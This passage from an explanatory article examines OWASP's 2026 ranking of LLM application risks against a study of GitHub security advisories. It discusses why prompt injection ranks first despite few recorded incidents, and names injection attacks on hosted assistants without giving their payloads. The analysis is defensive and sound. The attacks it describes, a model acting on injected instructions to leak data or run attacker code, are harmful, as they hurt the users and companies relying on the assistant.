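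Shifat and colleagues also looked at the CWE types of all 295 advisories. The most frequent were code injection (24), command injection (22) and unsafe deserialisation (22). Unsafe deserialisation is the weakness that let saved checkpoints run as code in LangGraph. The researchers found no new type of coding error specific to LLM systems. The 41 model-mediated flaws also fit existing types, and four kinds of injection account for 27 of them.

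### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

OWASP's earlier lists of LLM risks relied on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, OWASP also collected data on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, according to ReversingLabs, a software security company. Of these incidents, 6,639 (86 percent) had enough detail for automated classifiers to sort them into categories.

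The vote still counts for three quarters of the result:

score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents

OWASP reasons that a single noisy year of data should not override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. A quarter of the weight is enough to move a category when the vote and the data differ widely.

The table compares the ranking with the labels from the GitHub study. The advisories add up to more than 100 because some have several labels.

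| Category | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | GitHub advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | 17 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | 20 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | 44 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | 17 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Hidden context exposure (in 2025, system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 | 0 |
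| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | 12 |

Prompt injection is still first, although by raw incident counts it wouldn't be in the top ten at all, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports. This is a puzzling result for the formula. If OWASP had averaged places, prompt injection would have scored at best

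0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5.

Invicti writes that the vote and the data fully agree on sensitive information disclosure. If that means it ranked second in both, its score would be 2.0 and it would now lead the list. In that case, OWASP must have combined something other than rankings, such as the size of each category's vote, or made an allowance for prompt injection.

The rise of excessive agency has better support. In OWASP (2026), the project's September announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity says expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this point. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it benefits from that conclusion, but excessive agency was also the second most common label in the GitHub study. OWASP and the GitHub study may share some records, since OWASP also used public vulnerability databases.

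Misinformation's rank in the incident data depends heavily on which databases are included. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, the widest gap on the list. None of the 100 GitHub advisories had that label, since a confident wrong answer is not normally a flaw in a package and nobody would file an advisory about it. Most of the misinformation incidents therefore probably came from the database of AI harms.

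The word "incident" can also be misleading, because a vulnerability record doesn't mean that anyone was attacked. For example, a separate public dataset, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, includes disclosed vulnerabilities and researchers' demonstrations as well as real breaches. It even has an entry for each type of attack that a widely used testing tool can try. OWASP's total of 7,714 should likewise not be taken as a count of successful attacks.

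### Does defence explain the low count for prompt injection?

In a report quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP offers an explanation for the gap between the vote and the data on prompt injection: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Results for Opus 5 and other recent models partly support this explanation, since attacks that once worked easily now often fail.

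But missing records would also lower the count. When a company repairs a flaw on its own servers, customers have nothing to install, and the company may never request a CVE number. SalesBleed has none, although EchoLeak received one. A count based mainly on public databases will therefore miss some of the most serious injection flaws.

The way OWASP sorted its incidents may matter even more. In the GitHub study, 10 of the 18 advisories labelled as prompt injection also had the label for improper output handling, 10 had the label for excessive agency, and 7 had both. At least

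10 + 10 − 7 = 13

of the 18 therefore had another label. If OWASP's classifiers put each incident in a single category, they may have filed many injections under the damage that followed. Prompt injection would then have a low count even if it started a large share of the attacks. ReversingLabs doesn't say whether an incident could have more than one category.

Researchers have found working injection attacks on products from Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and Atlassian, which is also evidence against defence as the main explanation. If strong defences kept clean exploits out of the databases, attacks on the best-defended products should mostly fail. Defences did make some of these attacks harder, including EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, so OWASP is right that defence reduces the number of successful attacks. But enough attacks still succeed that defence is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

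Evidence of real attacks is mixed. The attackers who targeted Langflow in 2026 used flaws that did not depend on a model's behavior, and neither EchoLeak nor SalesBleed has a known victim. This suggests that criminals may prefer easier methods, which would be another reason for the low count. But the web scan that Damianakis and Psounis cite and the "Summarize with AI" buttons both show that people do try injection outside the laboratory. Some of those attempts were marketing rather than crime, and none depended on a flaw in a particular package, so a vulnerability database would not list them.

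OWASP's explanation is also hard to test because OWASP interprets low and high counts differently. It takes the low count for prompt injection as a sign of good defence, and the high count for misinformation as a sign that practitioners underestimate the danger. It would presumably have taken a high count for prompt injection as support for ranking it first, too. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, any protection must come mostly from the software around the model.

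OWASP could make its explanation testable by publishing the counts for each database and allowing several categories per incident. Until then, missing records and the sorting method are at least as likely as defence to be the main cause.

### Which faults never reach a database

Suppose Maria's company finds one fault in each zone of its assistant.

| Zone | Fault | Likely to get a public advisory? |
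|---|---|---|
| Prompt builder | the company's own code cuts off the rules when an email is too long | no |
| Retriever and index | the company set it to mix outside email with internal documents | no |
| Access-control filter | searches run under an account that can read everything | no |
| Tool orchestrator | an installed tool doesn't check file paths | yes |
| Workflow engine | the company's own retry code can pay an engineer twice | no |
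| Renderer | an installed Markdown library lets scripts through | yes |

The company would fix all six faults, but only the two in shared packages would matter to anyone outside the company. Someone who studied the public records would therefore conclude that the company's problems were in the tool orchestrator and the renderer, the same two zones with the 41 model-mediated flaws.

Vulnerability records are especially likely to omit faults in prompts, retrieval and permissions because developers usually write or configure these parts for one company. A prompt template contains that company's rules, and an access-control filter depends on its staff and folders. If a manager has shared a folder too widely, there is no software flaw to report. An advisory also normally names a version that fixes the problem, but no version of a prompt builder can guarantee that a model will ignore a malicious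 email.

Some flaws in these zones get advisories when they are in a shared package, as the template flaws in spacy-llm and PySpur did. But advisories have no field for whether a model took part in the attack, so Shifat and colleagues had to read each one to find out. Their keyword search would have missed advisories that didn't use LLM terms, and they left out notices that vendors publish elsewhere.

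Studies of application code can find flaws that advisories leave out. *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined open-source applications that combine a model with retrieval and found that integration defects, which are mistakes in how an application's own code connects to its model, were common. The study is now two years old, and its results aren't comparable with a count of vulnerabilities because such defects can make an application slow or unreliable without making it insecure.

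### Old bugs in new products, or missing evidence?

One interpretation of these records is that LLM applications mostly have familiar bugs. Shifat and colleagues found the same coding errors that occur in other software. Most of the flaws that Ma and colleagues examined didn't need a model, and neither did the Langflow flaws that attackers exploited. On this interpretation, a company should spend most of its effort on updates, logins and input checks.

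The other interpretation is that the databases leave out most of the new kinds of flaw. Analysts have to describe each flaw with an existing CWE type, so a study that counts these types will rarely find a new one. The records list the flaw in LangChain's calculator as injection, which is accurate, but the entry doesn't show that the attacker got the model to write the code. Many attacks on hosted assistants are missing altogether, and so are faults in a company's own prompts and permissions.

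Published attacks probably exaggerate the share of model-mediated flaws in hosted products, just as the databases understate it. Those on Copilot, Agentforce and ChatGPT mostly used prompt injection, while advisories for open-source packages mostly describe ordinary flaws. But security firms choose what to publicise, and a new kind of attack attracts more attention than a missing login. Hosted products also have ordinary flaws, such as the shared environment in Google's Dialogflow.

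Evidence from several studies with different samples suggests that the bugs in packages a company installs are mostly of familiar kinds. The company can respond by updating quickly and checking what its tools do with their arguments. The records can't show whether the same is true of a complete application, because they contain so little about the parts the company built itself. A developer who finds no known vulnerabilities in an assistant's packages still knows almost nothing about the security of its prompts, index or permissions, and has to test those separately.
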